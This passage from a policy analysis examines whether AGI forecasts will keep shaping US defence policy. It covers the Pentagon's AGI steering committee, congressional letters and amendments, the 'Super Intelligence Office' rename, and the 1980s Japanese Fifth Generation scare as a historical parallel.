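| Committee ends | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

The bill treated AGI as something the Pentagon would one day adopt. The law calls for a policy on any system more advanced than today's, whether or not it amounts to AGI. Sceptics can support that more easily. Without a definition of AGI, nobody can prove that the committee was set up to prepare for something that never came. The coalition framework would predict these changes, since lawmakers weakened the disputed forecast and kept the duty to watch rivals. GPT-5 may have encouraged the rewriting, but negotiators often soften a bill to get it passed.

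The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence by 30 June that it had done so or that the committee had met. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the committee may have been working without one. They point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report was due. Its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon and might hand the work to subordinates with less power to settle disagreements.

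Comparing the AGI committee with bodies set up in other parts of the same act gives a rough idea of Congress's priorities. Section 1533 created a team to set standards for the AI models that the Pentagon uses. It runs until the end of 2030 and must brief Congress within 30 days of important milestones. A task force that gives staff a safe place to try AI tools runs until the start of 2030. The AGI committee has the shortest life of the three, although anyone who expected AGI by 2028 would have good reason to keep it going through that year.

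An office can also outlive the interest that created it. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing responsible use of AI, but by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The seven empty posts are better evidence of how much the department valued the work than the office's survival is.

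The steering committee does have a supporter in Congress, Jim Banks, who wrote to Hegseth in March 2026 to ask for a briefing within 60 days. In the letter, published by his office in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he asks whether AI could become good enough at AI research to give one country a lasting lead, and how the Pentagon would notice if China were close to that point. These questions concern the mechanism behind many short forecasts rather than the date, and Banks doesn't commit to a date himself. He writes that nobody knows whether progress will be rapid or slow, and that it is wise to prepare for "a variety of possibilities".

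In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment to the next defence bill that would have given the Pentagon a permanent-sounding "AGI Preparedness Initiative". Filing an amendment takes little support, so this one shows only that at least one member still wanted AGI named in law. But the defence act gives such members a new chance every year. Basumallik and colleagues cite a programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons that began as an amendment to a defence act and grew through later defence acts.

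The word "superintelligence" has lasted better so far than the committee's work. After the White House accord and the creation of the Super Intelligence Force, the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026. It said that the mission had not changed and that existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes the government as adopting "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If officials now use the word for ordinary software, their use of it is poor evidence that they expect machines far beyond human ability, and the name of Trump's force is weaker evidence of short timelines than it first seemed.

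### Japan's Fifth Generation

The US government has reacted before to an AI forecast with a specific date. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Two years later, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a popular book that Japan might take over the computer industry.

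American companies formed a research consortium, and in 1984 Congress relaxed competition law so that firms could do research together with less legal risk. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade. DARPA's managers had already wanted to do much of this work, and the Japanese threat helped them persuade Congress to fund it.

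The forecast did badly. By 1992 the Japanese project had built working parallel computers, but they had few commercial uses and couldn't hold the conversations the project's planners had imagined. DARPA had already lost patience with its own AI work, and in the late 1980s it cut some of the projects and moved Strategic Computing towards faster computers in general.

The belief that America was losing to Japan lasted longer than the belief in Japan's thinking machines. In 1987 the government agreed to help pay for Sematech, another consortium, to compete with Japan in making chips. Fear of Japan faded in the 1990s, when Japan's economy stagnated and American technology companies flourished. The 1984 law is still in force, probably because companies find it useful for reasons unrelated to the Fifth Generation.

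This history fits the coalition framework well. The specific forecast failed first, the rivalry lasted until outside events weakened it, and a law with a general purpose outlived both. Kingdon's theory also explains why patience ran out when results were slow and costly. Policies inspired by an AGI forecast might likewise survive a missed date, but not necessarily with their original aims. DARPA kept its programme alive by changing its purpose, and a committee set up to prepare for AGI could just as easily end up overseeing chatbot purchases.

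The comparison has serious limits. Japan published a plan with a budget and an end date, so outsiders could tell when it had fallen short, but people may argue for years about whether AGI has arrived. Governments also paid for much of the AI research of the 1980s, and American work slowed when DARPA cut its spending. Private companies now pay for most frontier research, so a sceptical official can cancel a committee without slowing AI research.

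The most important difference from the 1980s is that millions of people already use the technology. Stanley said that up to two million people a week were using the Pentagon's AI platform by September 2026, compared with perhaps 80,000 users of AI across the department before the platform was introduced. Few officials in 1985 could try a Fifth Generation computer. If direct learning matters, officials' beliefs about AI should now depend much more on their own experience and less on what a rival has announced. Not many people in the 1980s feared that the machines would escape human control, so the history is little help in predicting how long that fear will last.

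### Planning for AGI without predicting it

Banks's "variety of possibilities" is an example of contingency planning. Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND made the general case for such planning in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025). Their examples are the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which forced a president to abandon his priorities. Officials could have foreseen many of the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult versions. Chorev and Predd want national security leaders to prepare for shocks from AI whether they are "bullish or bearish" about it.

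A belief restated this way should last longer, because a plan is easier to justify than a crash programme. Suppose preparing a plan costs $10 million and would save $1 billion if AGI arrived in the next three years. The plan is worth the money if the probability of AGI arriving in that time is above 1%. A crash programme that costs $500 million and would save the same amount is worth it only if the probability is above 50%.

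At the start of 2026, the official who was torn between the near and distant views thought AGI by 2028 was 58% likely, and she could support both measures. If 2028 passes without AGI and each view makes its forecast three years later, she will put 14% on the view that gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2031 and 86% on the view that gives a 10% chance. Her new estimate will be about 21%, so she should drop the programme and keep the plan.

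Support for contingency planning also survives staff turnover better. A new recruit who thinks AGI by 2028 is unlikely can still agree that the Pentagon should have a plan for it. If that raised the share of recruits who accept the idea from 20% to 50%, the share of the office that accepts it after four years would be about 50% instead of 30%.

However, the belief has lasted partly by becoming weaker. Someone can believe that AGI might arrive soon enough to plan for while thinking that it probably won't. Finding that belief in a government document in 2030 therefore wouldn't show that the forecast "AGI will probably arrive by 2028" had survived.

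Timing still matters when officials treat AGI as a contingency. Chorev and Predd support their case by saying the shocks could come this decade, or even during the current presidential term. If AGI were certain not to arrive before 2060, few officials would spend much on it now. Officials also need staff for problems that have already happened, and they will usually put those first unless a date gives them a deadline. Advocates may therefore need a forecast to get a plan written, and may also need to present AGI as a contingency so that officials keep using the plan after the forecast has failed.

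If no system is widely accepted as AGI by the end of 2028, officials will very probably still want to beat China and will probably still have some plans for more advanced AI, but fewer will say when they expect AGI. A dramatic accident or a sudden acceleration in AI research could change that within weeks, as the alarm of September 2026 showed.

The steering committee's report should give an early indication of which beliefs are lasting. Under Section 1535, as AGORA reproduces it, the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. If the report includes probabilities, the signs that would change them and a request for funding, that would be good evidence that short timelines still influence the department. A report that mostly describes existing programmes would suggest that they don't. Unless Congress extends its mandate, the committee will close eleven months after the report is due, a year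 before anyone can say whether the forecasts for 2028 were wrong.
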